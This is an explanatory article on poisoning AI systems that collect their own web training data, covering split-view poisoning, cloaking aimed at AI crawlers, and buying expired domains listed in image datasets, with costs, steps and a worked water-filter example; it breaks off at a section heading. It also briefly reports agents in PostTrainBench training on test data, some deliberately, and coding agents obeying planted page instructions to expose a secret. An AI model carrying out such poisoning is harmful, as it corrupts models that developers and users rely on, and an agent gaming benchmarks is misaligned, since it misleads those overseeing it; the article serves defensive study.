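# Poisoning attacks on AI systems that gather their own training data from the web

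## How AI systems collect their own training data, and where an attacker can reach them

Most large AI models learn from material that their developers copied from the public web. A single training set can hold billions of pages or images, far more than people can check, so developers rely on automatic filters and on models' ability to tolerate a good deal of random error. A poisoning attack places data in a model's training set to make the model behave as the attacker wants. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that tiny amounts of such data can cause mistakes of the attacker's choosing, even in models that cope well with random noise.

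People usually decide what goes into a training set, even if they only choose the filter. Some newer systems decide for themselves: they search the web, pick sources, train on what they find and then search again, with little human checking. We call these systems self-directed learners. Anyone who can get one to retrieve their page has some chance of changing the resulting model.

### What a poisoning attack is for

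NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes poisoning as an attack by someone who controls part of the training data, and its taxonomy includes targeted, backdoor and availability attacks. A targeted attack makes the model wrong on inputs the attacker chooses, such as photographs of one person, without changing the rest of its behaviour. A backdoor attack plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase or a small mark in an image. An availability attack makes the model worse overall. Models that answer questions can also be poisoned to repeat a false or slanted claim, for instance about a product's safety, to anyone who raises the subject.

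How easily a developer would notice an attack depends on its goal. General degradation shows up in any test of average accuracy. A backdoor or an error on one rare input hardly changes the average, because ordinary test questions do not contain the trigger or that input. A shifted belief shows up only if somebody checks that claim against a source the attacker did not reach, which is hard for a system that writes its own tests from what it has read.

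### Four ways of obtaining training data

In a fixed curated set, people choose the examples, check them and then freeze the collection. A familiar case is ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs on which much of modern image recognition was developed. Its standard version has about 1.2 million images. An attacker has to get a bad example past annotators who look at it, so early poisoning research put much effort into changes that a human eye would miss. Attackers don't need to hide their changes this way when the data is uncurated.

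An index dataset is a list of web addresses with labels, and each user downloads the content later. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion image addresses with captions. Distributing the images themselves would mean copying several hundred terabytes and would raise copyright and privacy concerns. Carlini and colleagues call this a distributed dataset, written as a set of pairs (url_i, c_i), where c_i is the label or caption. The list stays fixed, but the content behind each address can change. This makes split-view poisoning possible, in which an address returns harmless content when someone checks the source and different content when someone collects it for training.

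A snapshot is a stored copy of web content from one moment, and everyone who downloads it gets the same content. Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, both publish snapshots regularly. An attacker can't alter a snapshot by changing the source after the copying ends, but can still use frontrunning poisoning, which means briefly changing a source just before it is copied. The snapshot keeps the change even after moderators undo it on the source.

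A self-directed learner composes its queries as it goes, and what it finds affects what it looks for next, so its collection has no list and no single copying date. The other methods involve a list or an archive that an outsider can inspect and a defender can fingerprint before anyone trains on it. A self-directed learner leaves a comparable record only if its designers had it record each item's provenance, meaning where the item came from, when the system fetched it and who controlled the source.

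In practice, the categories overlap. A self-directed learner can search within an index dataset, or download someone else's snapshot because the description looked useful, and it then inherits that dataset's existing weaknesses.

### The collection loop

An AI system that gathers its own training data repeats a cycle called its collection loop. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) divides a similar cycle into data acquisition, data selection, model optimization and inference refinement, with automatic evaluation throughout. A finer division of the acquisition stage is more useful for studying poisoning, because outsiders have most of their influence there.

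| Step | What the learner does | What an outsider can influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a query | Turns a goal, or a gap in its knowledge, into search terms | Nothing directly at first. The attacker can guess likely queries and look for a data void, a query for which little reliable content exists |
| 2. Rank sources | Takes a search engine's ordering, or makes its own | The wording, links and apparent authority of pages (search-ranking manipulation) |
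| 3. Fetch | Downloads the chosen items | Everything on a page the attacker controls, including cloaking, which means serving different content depending on who asks |
| 4. Filter | Applies a selection rule, the score or test that decides which items to train on | The item itself, which the attacker can shape to score well |
| 5. Train | Updates the model on what remains | Nothing beyond the data that got this far |
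| 6. Choose the next query | Uses scores or test results to decide where to look next | Those scores and results, through planted items that earlier rounds accepted |

The sixth step distinguishes a self-directed learner from an ordinary web crawler with a filter. An item planted in a snapshot does damage only in training, but in a loop it can also affect which items the system collects next. Real systems vary in the number and order of their steps, and what an attacker would have to do depends on these details.

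### Internet Explorer: an image model that searches for its own examples

*Internet Explorer* (Li, Brown and colleagues, 2023), which is unrelated to the Microsoft browser, describes an early and unusually well-documented system that directs its search towards the data it needs most. Two earlier systems learned from the web without directing their searches this way. NELL (2010) continually extracted beliefs from web text, which a human periodically curated, and NEIL (2013) learned visual concepts from Google image results.

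The user supplies a small set of unlabelled pictures, called the target dataset, and the system searches the web for images that will help a model understand pictures of that kind.

1. The system draws a concept from WordNet, a dictionary-like database with 146,347 noun entries. At the start every concept is equally likely. A small language model adds a modifier, so that "duck" might become "baby duck".
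2. It sends the phrase to Google Images and downloads the top 100 results.
3. It trains on a mixture of the new images, images kept from earlier rounds and the target dataset. The training is self-supervised: the network learns to match two altered versions of the same image, without using any caption.
4. It scores each new image for relevance. The score is the average cosine similarity, in the network's own internal representation, between the new image and its 15 nearest neighbours in the target dataset.
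5. It keeps the better-scoring half for later rounds.
6. It rates each concept it has tried by the average of that concept's ten best images, and changes the odds of drawing every concept accordingly.

In the last step, a statistical method called Gaussian process regression predicts scores for untried concepts from their closeness in meaning to tried ones. If "golden retriever" brought in useful pictures, "labrador retriever" gets a high prediction too. The system adds one standard deviation to each prediction, which favours concepts with uncertain predictions. Li and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, this step speeds up finding all relevant concepts by a factor of about s log s, where s is the size of a cluster of related concepts, or roughly 460 at their estimate of s ≈ 100. The 250 highest-rated concepts then share 80% of the probability, the next 750 share 10%, and the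 other 145,000 or so share the remaining 10%.

The method runs on a single desktop machine with one graphics card, making more than 10,000 queries and downloading over a million images in 30 to 40 hours. On Birdsnap, a bird-identification dataset, it raised accuracy from 39.9% to 54.4%, while searching for random concepts gave 39.6%. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, accuracy rose from 85.3% to 89.6%, slightly above CLIP, a well-known model trained on 400 million images. Only about 0.3% of the vocabulary is relevant to the pet dataset, yet relevant pictures made up most of the downloads by the third iteration.

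Several features of Li and colleagues' design would affect what an attacker could do, although they were not studying attackers. The published algorithm trains on each new batch before it discards the lower-scoring half, so a planted image would get at least one round of training even if it scored badly. The words around an image help decide whether the search engine returns it, and the image alone decides its score. Someone who owns the page controls both, whereas an attacker on an index dataset cannot change the captions. The choice of score also matters, because a selection rule can misfire even without an attacker. When the team used the single nearest neighbour instead of 15, a few odd pictures in the target dataset, which nobody had planted, were enough to make the system give high scores to zebras and books while it was meant to be learning about food.

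### ALAS: from web pages to questions and answers

Internet Explorer learns what things look like. A system that trains on text can take in claims, and there a shifted belief becomes possible. Atreja (2025), in *ALAS*, describes a language-model system that updates its own knowledge past the date at which its original training data stopped. The user names a domain, such as recent Python releases, and the system does the rest:

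- A planning step writes a syllabus of topics.
- A research agent searches the web on each topic, with a preference for recent material, and writes questions and answers with citations.
- A commercial service fine-tunes the model on those pairs (fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set).
- A second language model acts as judge and grades the updated model's answers.
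- Wrong answers go into a further round of training, called direct preference optimization, which works on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.
- The planner then revises the syllabus. Topics below a mastery threshold, typically 90%, get remedial material, and mastered topics branch into advanced ones.

Each new round starts from the model that the last one produced. The loop stops when accuracy levels off or the budget runs out.

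Reported accuracy rose from about 15% to 90% on Python features after two rounds, and from under 10% to about 85% on recent security vulnerabilities after one. These results deserve some caution because they come from a single-author preprint that used test sets of 50 and 40 questions and a language model as the grader, and its introduction still has an unfilled placeholder for a result. When Atreja removed the web research and let the model write its training data from memory, accuracy on new facts did not improve. The new knowledge therefore came from the web pages, and a false page could presumably have taught the model false information.

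ALAS has several safeguards. The research agent requests several independent sources and favours primary documentation. The system stores the address and retrieval time of every source, drops citations to domains on a configurable blocklist, and can restrict some sources to an approved list. It adopts a new model only if accuracy on a test set rises by at least one percentage point and certain protected topics do not get worse. This last rule would probably stop general degradation, but it would do much less against a false belief, because the reference answers appear to come from the same research. The printed algorithm evaluates the model on the generated question-answer set. If that set contained a false claim, a model that had learned it would score as correct, and a model that still gave the true answer would go back for correction. Atreja names data poisoning as a risk and suggests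 sandboxing, approved lists and agreement across sources as mitigations, but reports no tests of them.

Rewriting also affects which attacks can work, because the model trains only on another model's paraphrase of the page. A claim can survive paraphrasing, but an odd string of characters meant as a backdoor trigger seems less likely to. Atreja's experiments do not test this.

### The post-training agents of 2026

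ALAS follows a fixed plan that a programmer wrote, whereas more recent systems get a goal and a computer. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can carry out post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent is a language model that can run commands, write files and search the web. It receives a small base model, a target benchmark, one high-end graphics processor and ten hours, but no training data or starter code.

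The instructions give the agent "complete freedom" over data sources and training methods. "Internet access is unrestricted", and there is no user to consult. The *PostTrainBench* page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the same terms. The agent may not cheat by training on the benchmark's test questions, altering the scoring script or handing in a different model. A second language model inspects the code afterwards for training on test data and for swapped models, but does not check whether the sources were trustworthy.

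In one run that Rank and colleagues publish in condensed form, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web for a coding dataset by name and put together 203,178 training examples. The first attempt ran out of time, so it cut the data to 20,000 examples, later used 30,000, and raised the model's score on a programming test from 0% to 37.3%. It also wrote a filter to look for leaked test questions. Agents in other runs also mostly used ready-made public datasets, and sometimes wrote examples themselves. An attacker may therefore reach these agents less through ordinary web pages than through sites where anyone can upload a dataset with a convincing description.

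Accidents in the same experiments suggest how much agents trust a dataset's description. The public copy of one benchmark has a subset labeled "train" that actually contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 loaded a public coding dataset that included problems derived from the test. No attacker was involved, and some of the other violations the team found were clearly deliberate. But in both of these cases, forbidden material reached the model under an innocuous label, and an attacker's data could reach it the same way.

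*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a more structured process, with set procedures for selecting, constructing and validating data, for training and evaluation, and for planning the next round from the failures of the last. Validation looks for garbage text, corrupted or duplicate examples, unrealistic synthetic patterns and leaked test data. None of those checks would catch a fluent, well-formatted example that is false. The agent also rarely decides where data comes from. Its logged runs contain 725 actions that read the content of a dataset and 18 that look for a source.

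However, *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lim and colleagues in which agents repeatedly repaired their code and retrained but rarely revised their initial strategy in response to feedback. If that holds generally, the sixth step of the loop is weaker in these agents than in Internet Explorer, so an attacker would gain less by trying to steer later rounds, and the first choice of data would matter more.

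### How far such systems are in real use

All of these are research systems. Internet Explorer is a laboratory demonstration, ALAS is a prototype, and PostTrainBench works with models of at most four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the March 2026 *PostTrainBench* paper, the best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the versions that professional teams released. Scores have risen quickly since then. The conference version of the paper reports 27.9% for the best agent, and Zheng and colleagues raised the score of GLM-5.3, an openly available model, from 36.56 to 48.24 by training it on records of earlier training experiments. Their score covers six tasks instead of seven, so it is not exactly comparable with the others.

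Language models already help to choose the text in large public training sets. FineWeb-Edu, for example, selects educational pages using a classifier trained on a model's ratings. Craw4LLM makes the selection during crawling, by predicting which addresses are worth visiting. According to Yang and colleagues, it gets more than 95% of the best attainable performance from 21% of the pages. They suggest that stronger models could in future put together the entire process, from choosing domains to revising their own filters.

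Most measured poisoning results come from fixed datasets or from agents that search the web without training on what they read, so applying them to systems that gather their own training data is an inference.

### The attacker's position

The main concern is an outsider with modest means. Carlini and colleagues assume a relatively unskilled attacker with no inside knowledge who can change the content of a small number of web addresses. In their experiments on image datasets, they worked out what such an attacker could do with budgets of $60 and $1,000. In NIST's terms, this attacker controls some training data but not the model's parameters or source code. Without breaking into anything, they can publish new pages, edit pages that are open to public editing, and buy abandoned web property, such as domain names whose registration has lapsed. As of 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real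 attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, and they suggested that earlier research had not addressed how an attacker would get data into a training set.

Their answer depends on a published list or timetable. The attacker can read the index to see which addresses are included, or look up when the next snapshot will reach a page, and can then act without, in their words, "guessing beforehand which parts of the web will be collected". An attacker targeting a self-directed learner has to make that guess. To calculate the expected number of planted items that reach training, multiply the number of times the learner makes each query by the number of planted items it fetches from the results and the share of those that pass the filter, then add up the products for all queries. Any of these factors may be zero for a self-directed learner.

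If Internet Explorer's ranking of concepts stayed fixed, each of the top 250 would come up about 32 times in 10,000 queries. An attacker who planted one image in each of a concept's 32 result lists would supply 32 of the million images downloaded, a poison rate (the attacker's share of the training data) of about 0.003%. Carlini and colleagues cite attacks on other kinds of image model that succeeded at a lower rate, 0.001%. An image planted under one of the 145,000 lowest-ranked concepts would most likely never be downloaded.

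The attacker must therefore predict what the learner will look for, or steer it. Some searches are easy to predict. Anyone who knew that the learning system Internet Explorer was working on pets could have guessed that it would soon search for dog breeds. An attacker can also run a copy of a public system with a plausible goal and watch where it goes, although a second run might not follow the same path. Systems like ALAS are also vulnerable because they look for recent facts, and an attacker's page on a recent topic may have only a handful of competitors. If the attacker can't predict the searches, they can try to make a page or dataset rank well for many different queries so that the learner finds it. A wrong guess does little harm to the attack, because the learner can still find the page in a later round of the loop.

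## Split-view poisoning: pages that change between checking and collection

To poison an index dataset, an attacker only has to change what some of the listed addresses return after the dataset's makers have collected the originals.

### The formal model

Carlini and colleagues write t_i for the time at which the dataset's maintainer first collected item i. A user training on the dataset downloads the item later, at time t_i′. Let x_i be the content the maintainer received and x_i′ the content the user receives. A faithful copy of the dataset has x_i′ = x_i for every item, but nothing in the index enforces this. An attacker who changes the content at a time t̂_i, with t_i < t̂_i < t_i′, and still controls the address at t_i′, chooses x_i′.

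The attacker doesn't need to know t_i′ as long as they keep control of the address. Carlini and colleagues bought some lapsed domains that appear in popular datasets and logged the requests. Some users downloaded the images in Conceptual 12M, an index of about 12 million captioned images, in a few hours, while others took several weeks. Anyone who finishes downloading before t̂_i has a clean copy. Two laboratories can therefore train on copies of the same dataset, downloaded from the same index, of which only one is poisoned.

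The attack fails if users check each download against a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the original file. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that an attack that works only where this standard protection is missing does not expose a fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked the protection, and that three more datasets had appeared without it after they first published their findings. The reviewers are right to question how new the attack is to security research, but their objection does little to reduce the practical risk.

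### Why the captions stay fixed, and why that helps less than it seems

The index contains the captions. For datasets such as LAION-400M, software took each caption from the web page around the image during the original collection, and every user receives the same text. The images stay on other people's servers. Someone who takes over one of those servers can replace the image, but rewriting the page around it doesn't change the caption.

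The attacker cannot write false captions, but they can read all the existing ones in advance and choose which images to replace. To make a model mistake a particular photograph for an apple, they search the index for captions that contain the word "apple", keep those whose images sit on domains that are for sale, buy those domains, and return the photograph from all of the image addresses. The captions that described the original images now mislabel the photograph. An attacker who doesn't care about the subject can buy the domains that host the most images per dollar.

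### The LAION-400M experiment

Earlier researchers had poisoned models of this kind using datasets of about three million images and assumed that the attacker could write the captions. Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attack still works on a dataset more than 100 times larger when the attacker cannot change the captions.

The researchers trained a model with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. A CLIP model turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, and training moves each picture's embedding closer to that of its caption. To classify a picture, the model compares its embedding with those of the possible labels and picks the label with the most similar embedding. If the same photograph appears under 1,000 captions about apples, training should move its embedding closer to that of the word "apple".

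The experiment had two goals:

- **Misclassification.** The team chose ten labels from ImageNet, each of which appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap, buyable domains. For each label they picked one unrelated picture and put it in place of 1,000 images with matching captions.
- **False safety warnings.** They chose ten harmless pictures, and for each one replaced 1,000 images whose captions the LAION-400M index marks as unsafe. The aim was to make the safety filter supplied with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 flag the harmless picture. That filter compares a picture's embedding with those of a list of unsafe concepts.

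For each goal, the domains would have cost at most $1,000 in total. To save money, the team tested all twenty attacks in a single training run, which went through the dataset 32 times on 16 high-end graphics processors. The misclassification attack worked for 60% of its targets and the safety-filter attack for 90%. (The main text gives the second figure as "above 90%", which with ten pictures can differ by one picture at most.)

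The attack on each target poisoned 1,000 of 408 million image-caption pairs, or about 0.00025%. An appendix to the paper gives a figure ten times smaller, which appears to be an error. All twenty attacks together replaced up to 20,000 images, about 0.005% of the pairs.

The success rates are rough because each goal had only ten targets. If each target were an independent trial, six successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The attack was also crude, since it used 1,000 copies of one picture. Removing duplicate images before training would presumably have caught many of them, and Carlini and colleagues describe no such step in this experiment.

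The team replaced images only in their own local copy, and the domains they bought answered every image request with a "not found" error, so they did not poison anyone else's data. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the replaced images once they are in the training set. The evidence that an attacker could get them there comes separately, from the domain prices and the request logs.

### Looking for real attacks

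Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this, searching for domains that had changed owner since a dataset's release and now returned different images. By comparing the images' visual similarity, they found one such domain in CC-3M, an index of 3.3 million images. It belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M.

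An attack would be hard to notice because so many images change for ordinary reasons. By the team's measure, about 175 million images in LAION-400M, or 43% of the dataset, changed between its release in November 2021 and the team's download in April 2022. The changes affected 4.1 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. A defender who investigated every changed image would spend nearly all their time on websites that had resized or replaced pictures for their own reasons.

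The search would also have missed any owner who poisoned images on a domain they had held all along, and any server that identified the researchers' requests and returned the original images.

### Splitting the view by visitor

A server can also send different content to different visitors at the same time. Every request includes information about the visitor, such as a network address and usually a User-Agent, a line of text in which the software identifies itself. In cloaking, the server uses this information to decide what to send.

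Both forms of split view can be described using x(u, t, v), the content that address u returns at time t to visitor v. In the attack on LAION-400M, x changes with t, while under cloaking it changes with v, so a person and a crawler can open the same address at the same time and receive different pages. A defender who opens a cloaked page in a browser therefore learns very little about what the crawler stored.

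Cloaking is much older than AI crawlers. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, notes that websites have used it to mislead search engines and to hide phishing pages from security scanners. Artists' tools later used it against scrapers collecting training images. Spawning's Kudurru tracks scrapers' network addresses and blocks them or sends them unwanted content (Michigan Public, 2023). Spawning co-founder Mat Dryhurst says that Kudurru "shut down global AI image training" for two half-hour periods. HOLO's *Mat Dryhurst Resurfaces Prescient Data Defence Network* (2025) repeats this claim without a separate measurement.

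Kudurru's early tests worked against img2dataset, a popular program for downloading image datasets. It also seems to account for most of the traffic that Carlini and colleagues logged, since 77% of requests carried the User-Agent it always sends, which imitates a 2020 version of Firefox. An attacker who owned a domain in one of these indexes could probably have recognised most downloaders by that User-Agent alone and sent them a different picture, while showing everyone else the original.

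AI agents that browse the web are increasingly difficult for websites to detect, according to Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026) in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, because they can solve the tests meant to stop bots and imitate human behaviour, and some run on the user's own computer. But websites can still recognise many of them. Zychlinski points out that many agents run on the same few automation tools, which often leave traces in the browser, and that some companies publish how their agents identify themselves. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) profiles various agents using the timing of their requests, details of the network connection and the way they handle a page. It also notes that websites already send misleading content to bots they detect.

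### What tests of cloaking against AI systems have found

Zychlinski set up an internal website with a page of programming documentation. Human visitors saw the documentation, while agents saw a page with instructions to first prove their identity using a secret stored on the user's computer. Zychlinski tested Cursor, a coding assistant, with one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and reports that the attack succeeded in all cases. The test used only one website, and the paper does not give the number of attempts. The result concerns agents following hostile instructions rather than training on hostile data. Poisoning is easier in one respect, because the learner only has to keep the page's text and doesn't have to obey it.

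A test by the security company SPLX is closer to poisoning because it altered facts and used no instructions. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes how the company invented a job and five candidates, each with a résumé on its own web page. For one candidate, the server sent AI visitors a version with inflated job titles and achievements. Atlas gave her 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that human visitors saw, she got 26 points and came last. The other four candidates' scores did not change, so the altered résumé is the likely cause. But SPLX supplied the human versions as downloaded files, published only one ranking for each condition, and has a commercial interest in the problem.

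Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test to find out which crawlers supply which chatbots, not as an attack. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, they built 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten details, such as a home town, that differed for every visitor. They counted visits with the same User-Agent and network operator as one visitor, and each site had 592 visitors on average. After two months they asked 22 commercial chatbots about the sites, and 18 of the chatbots repeated details that a site had shown to only one visitor.

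So content that a server varies by visitor can reach the output of widely used AI systems. But the questions named the invented person or company, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot would have found these pages while researching something else. The chatbots also looked up the pages in response to users' questions and weren't trained on them.

Some evidence suggests that text intended for crawlers reaches training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied three tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. Two of them, Nepenthes and Iocaine, trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. The third, Poison Fountain, supplies fluent text and code with deliberate errors. In Common Crawl, the team found 564 distinct documents from three addresses running such tools. They also found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a public training set for language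 models. Both counts are tiny relative to the size of the collections, and they don't show whether human visitors to the same addresses would have seen something else.

A self-directed learner may run into a split view even when nobody is attacking it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers a tool called AI Labyrinth. *Scraping the Web?* explains that this tool leads unwanted bots to AI-generated decoy pages to waste their computing resources. A learner that ignores a site's request not to crawl it could collect these pages.

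### Where a self-directed learner creates the gap itself

Split-view poisoning requires a learner to fetch the same address twice, once to decide whether the source is good and again to obtain the training data. Some learners fetch it only once. Internet Explorer, for example, uses the same downloaded copy of a picture for both scoring and training, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the picture in between. Other designs that seem natural for a self-directed learner do fetch twice.

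A learner may judge search results before fetching the pages. The short extract under a search result usually comes from a copy that the search engine's crawler made earlier, so the learner opens the page at a later time and as a different visitor. The two versions can differ a great deal. A week after Seiden and colleagues took some of their sites offline, seven of the eight chatbots that had repeated content collected by search engines' crawlers were still doing so. A learner that relies on the extract may never receive the text it approved, but applying its selection rule to the fetched page gives it a second chance to reject that page. If a learner instead trains on the search engine's stored copy, an attacker who serves poisoned text only to AI agents will miss it, while one who serves it to search engines' crawlers will reach it.

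A learner can also store addresses instead of content and download everything again at each retraining. This saves space and picks up genuine corrections, but it creates a private index dataset, and every retraining adds a new download time, t_i′. Outsiders can't read this index as they can read LAION's, but the owner of a listed site can see from the server's logs that the learner keeps coming back. If the learner also downloads the text again, the attacker can change the words as well as the pictures, and the learner loses the protection of fixed captions. The post-training agents that Rank and colleagues tested could face a similar problem with datasets they load by name. If the person who uploaded a dataset replaces the files, a script that passed inspection last month may load different data today, unless it specifies a version.

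Human reviewers may also see a different page from the one the learner collected. A reviewer who opens a source's address sees what the server sends to an ordinary browser. To check the training data, the reviewer needs the copy that the learner received.

### An example with a timeline

Suppose a learner keeps a language model up to date on household water filters. A small review site has correctly reported that filter B does not remove lead. The attacker wants the model to learn the opposite.

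| Day | What happens | What the address returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A search engine's crawler copies the review | The original, to everyone |
| 10 | The learner finds the review through a search, fetches it, scores it and trains on it. It stores the address | The original, to everyone |
| 12 | A person opens the address in a browser and approves the site as a source | The original, to everyone |
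| 40 | The attacker gains control of the site and changes the review for one visitor, the learner | The altered review to the learner, the original to everyone else |
| 60 | The learner retrains from its stored addresses. It does not score this page again, because the site is on the approved list | The altered review, to the learner |
| 61 | A user complains about the model's advice. The reviewer opens the address and finds nothing wrong | The original, to the reviewer |

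In the notation above, t = 10, t̂ = 40 and t′ = 60. The score on day 10 and the approval on day 12 don't prevent the attack because the page changes afterwards. The investigation on day 61 fails because of cloaking. Without cloaking, the reviewer would have seen the altered review and could have removed the site.

If the learner had trained again on the text it received on day 10, the change on day 40 would have had no effect. But the learner would also have missed any real correction to the review, a drawback for a system that is supposed to stay current. If the learner had scored the page again on day 60, the altered text would have had to pass the selection rule, though a rule based on relevance and good writing might well accept a fluent review with one false result. If the learner had kept the text from day 60, the reviewer could have compared it with the page in the browser and discovered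 the cloaking, but only after the model had trained on it.

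## Buying expired domains and other abandoned names

In the water-filter example, the attacker gained control of a review site on day 40. The attacker could have done this by buying the site's domain name if the owner had stopped paying for it.

### What the buyer inherits

Companies called registrars lease domain names for a fixed term, and the holder pays to renew. Holders stop paying when a project ends, a company closes or a renewal reminder goes to an old email address. After a grace period, anyone can register the name.

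The buyer gets the name but not the old site's files. However, anything that still refers to the name now leads to the buyer's server:

- **Dataset entries.** Every address on that domain in an index dataset now returns what the buyer chooses.
- **Incoming links.** Other websites keep linking to the old pages.
- **Search rank.** Search engines rank a site partly by its links and history, and a new owner may keep some of that advantage.
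- **Approved lists.** A list of trusted sites usually names the domain, not the person or company behind it.

People and software may still trust a domain after its owner abandons it. Security researchers call this residual trust, and people exploited it long before they thought of poisoning AI models. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work on attackers who took over domains that had belonged to defunct banks, that other websites still loaded code from, or that still received their former owners' email.

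*The Hairpin*, a women-run website, stopped publishing in 2018, and its domain expired in 2023. The trade publication Search Engine Journal reports that a Serbian DJ bought the domain and filled it with AI-generated articles. He kept some of the original articles but replaced the authors' names with those of men who had no online presence. He told *Wired* that he had bought the domain for its authority and reputation. He wanted web traffic, but someone who wanted to poison a model could have bought the same domain.

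### How much of each dataset was for sale

Carlini and colleagues called a domain expired if it had no record in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names. From two data centres, they looked up each domain in May and again in August 2022, and counted it as expired only if all four lookups failed. They called an expired domain buyable if at least one registrar offered it for sale in August 2022. They excluded names that speculators already held, because buying these is often slow and expensive.

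These tests find only the names that were available to register at the time. A domain that had lapsed and already had a new owner would pass the lookup, so the results understate how many domains had changed hands since the datasets' makers visited them.

Expired domains hosted between 0.09% and 6.48% of the images in the 13 datasets the team tabulated. The table below lists nine of these datasets, with the share of images that an attacker could control for $1,000. The last column multiplies that share by the dataset's size. The last two columns give minimums.

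| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
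| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 35,000 |

The share of a dataset that $1,000 buys ranges from 0.02% to 0.79% in the paper's text but from 0.01% to 0.61% in its table. The figures above follow the table. The team used Google Domains prices from July 2023 and assumed that the attacker first buys the domains with the most images per dollar, regardless of the captions.

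Older datasets generally have a larger share of images on expired domains, because more owners have had time to stop paying. But newer datasets are so much bigger that the same money buys far more images. In the LAION-400M training experiment, replacing 1,000 images was enough to attack one target, and $1,000 would have bought control of about 200,000. Not all of those images would be useful, because the attacker also needs suitable captions.

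Much smaller budgets would also have worked. According to the paper's text, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year, although the caption of its cost chart qualifies this with "often". For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 images. The attacker has to pay this every year for as long as they want new downloads to contain their images.

A dataset can be vulnerable as soon as it is released. Researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it came out, 30 August 2022, and found that an attacker could already have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. The dataset's makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the first domains they visited had expired before they published the index.

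### Who was still downloading the images

An attacker who buys these domains gains nothing if everyone already has a copy of the dataset. To find out how many people still downloaded the images, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of their ten original datasets: the three buyable domains with the most images and three others at random. From August 2022, their server recorded every request, and about 15 million arrived each month. Many came from ordinary web crawlers and other visitors, so the team counted a network address as downloading a dataset only if it met two conditions within the same period:

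- **Recall.** It requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the team's domains, including at least one from each of the six domains.
- **Precision.** At least half of its requests to the team's domains were for images in that dataset.

The precision rule excludes crawlers that explore whole websites, and the recall rule excludes people who open a single picture. For CC-3M, 2,401 network addresses requested images in a month. Of these, 2,007 passed the precision rule, 70 passed the recall rule, and 64 passed both.

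The team counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. (The server ran for twelve months, but the paper gives the total only for six.) Most downloaders requested the images in the same order as the dataset's index. That order is random, so they were very likely downloading the dataset, which supports the count.

The true number was probably higher, because the rules miss anyone who spreads a download over several network addresses and most people who download only part of a dataset. Researchers rarely download the billion-image datasets in full, but they often use subsets such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. But the logs don't show how many downloaders trained a model.

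Each domain's front page offered to return the name to its previous owner if it had lapsed by accident. Nobody got in touch.

### The search for real cases

In the search for real attacks described in the previous section, the team found only an advertising speculator in CC-3M. The team also had the original files for CC-3M, so it could compare exact fingerprints. It found two more domains that seemed to have new owners, but in both cases the old owner had only let the registration lapse temporarily and had re-encoded the images. For LAION-400M, the team checked a few thousand of the domains with changed images, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

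The CC-3M search covered only domains with more than ten images, so it would have missed an attacker who spread the images over many small sites. In LAION-400M, the team could compare images only by visual similarity, and an attacker can alter a picture so that it still scores as similar to the original. The team also inspected only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with at least one changed image. They last downloaded LAION-400M in August 2022, so the search could not have detected any later attack.

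### Later measurements

The revised version of the same paper has the most recent counts of expired domains. It added three datasets from 2023, in which expired domains hosted 0.09% to 0.24% of the images, a smaller share than in any of the older datasets. This may only be because fewer domains had had time to lapse.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines public comments as another way for outsiders to get content into training data. It detected comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive. Posting a comment is cheaper than buying a domain and possible on many more pages, but the commenter controls only the comment, which a moderator can delete. Someone who buys a domain controls every page on it for as long as they keep paying for it.

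### What search engines do about expired domains

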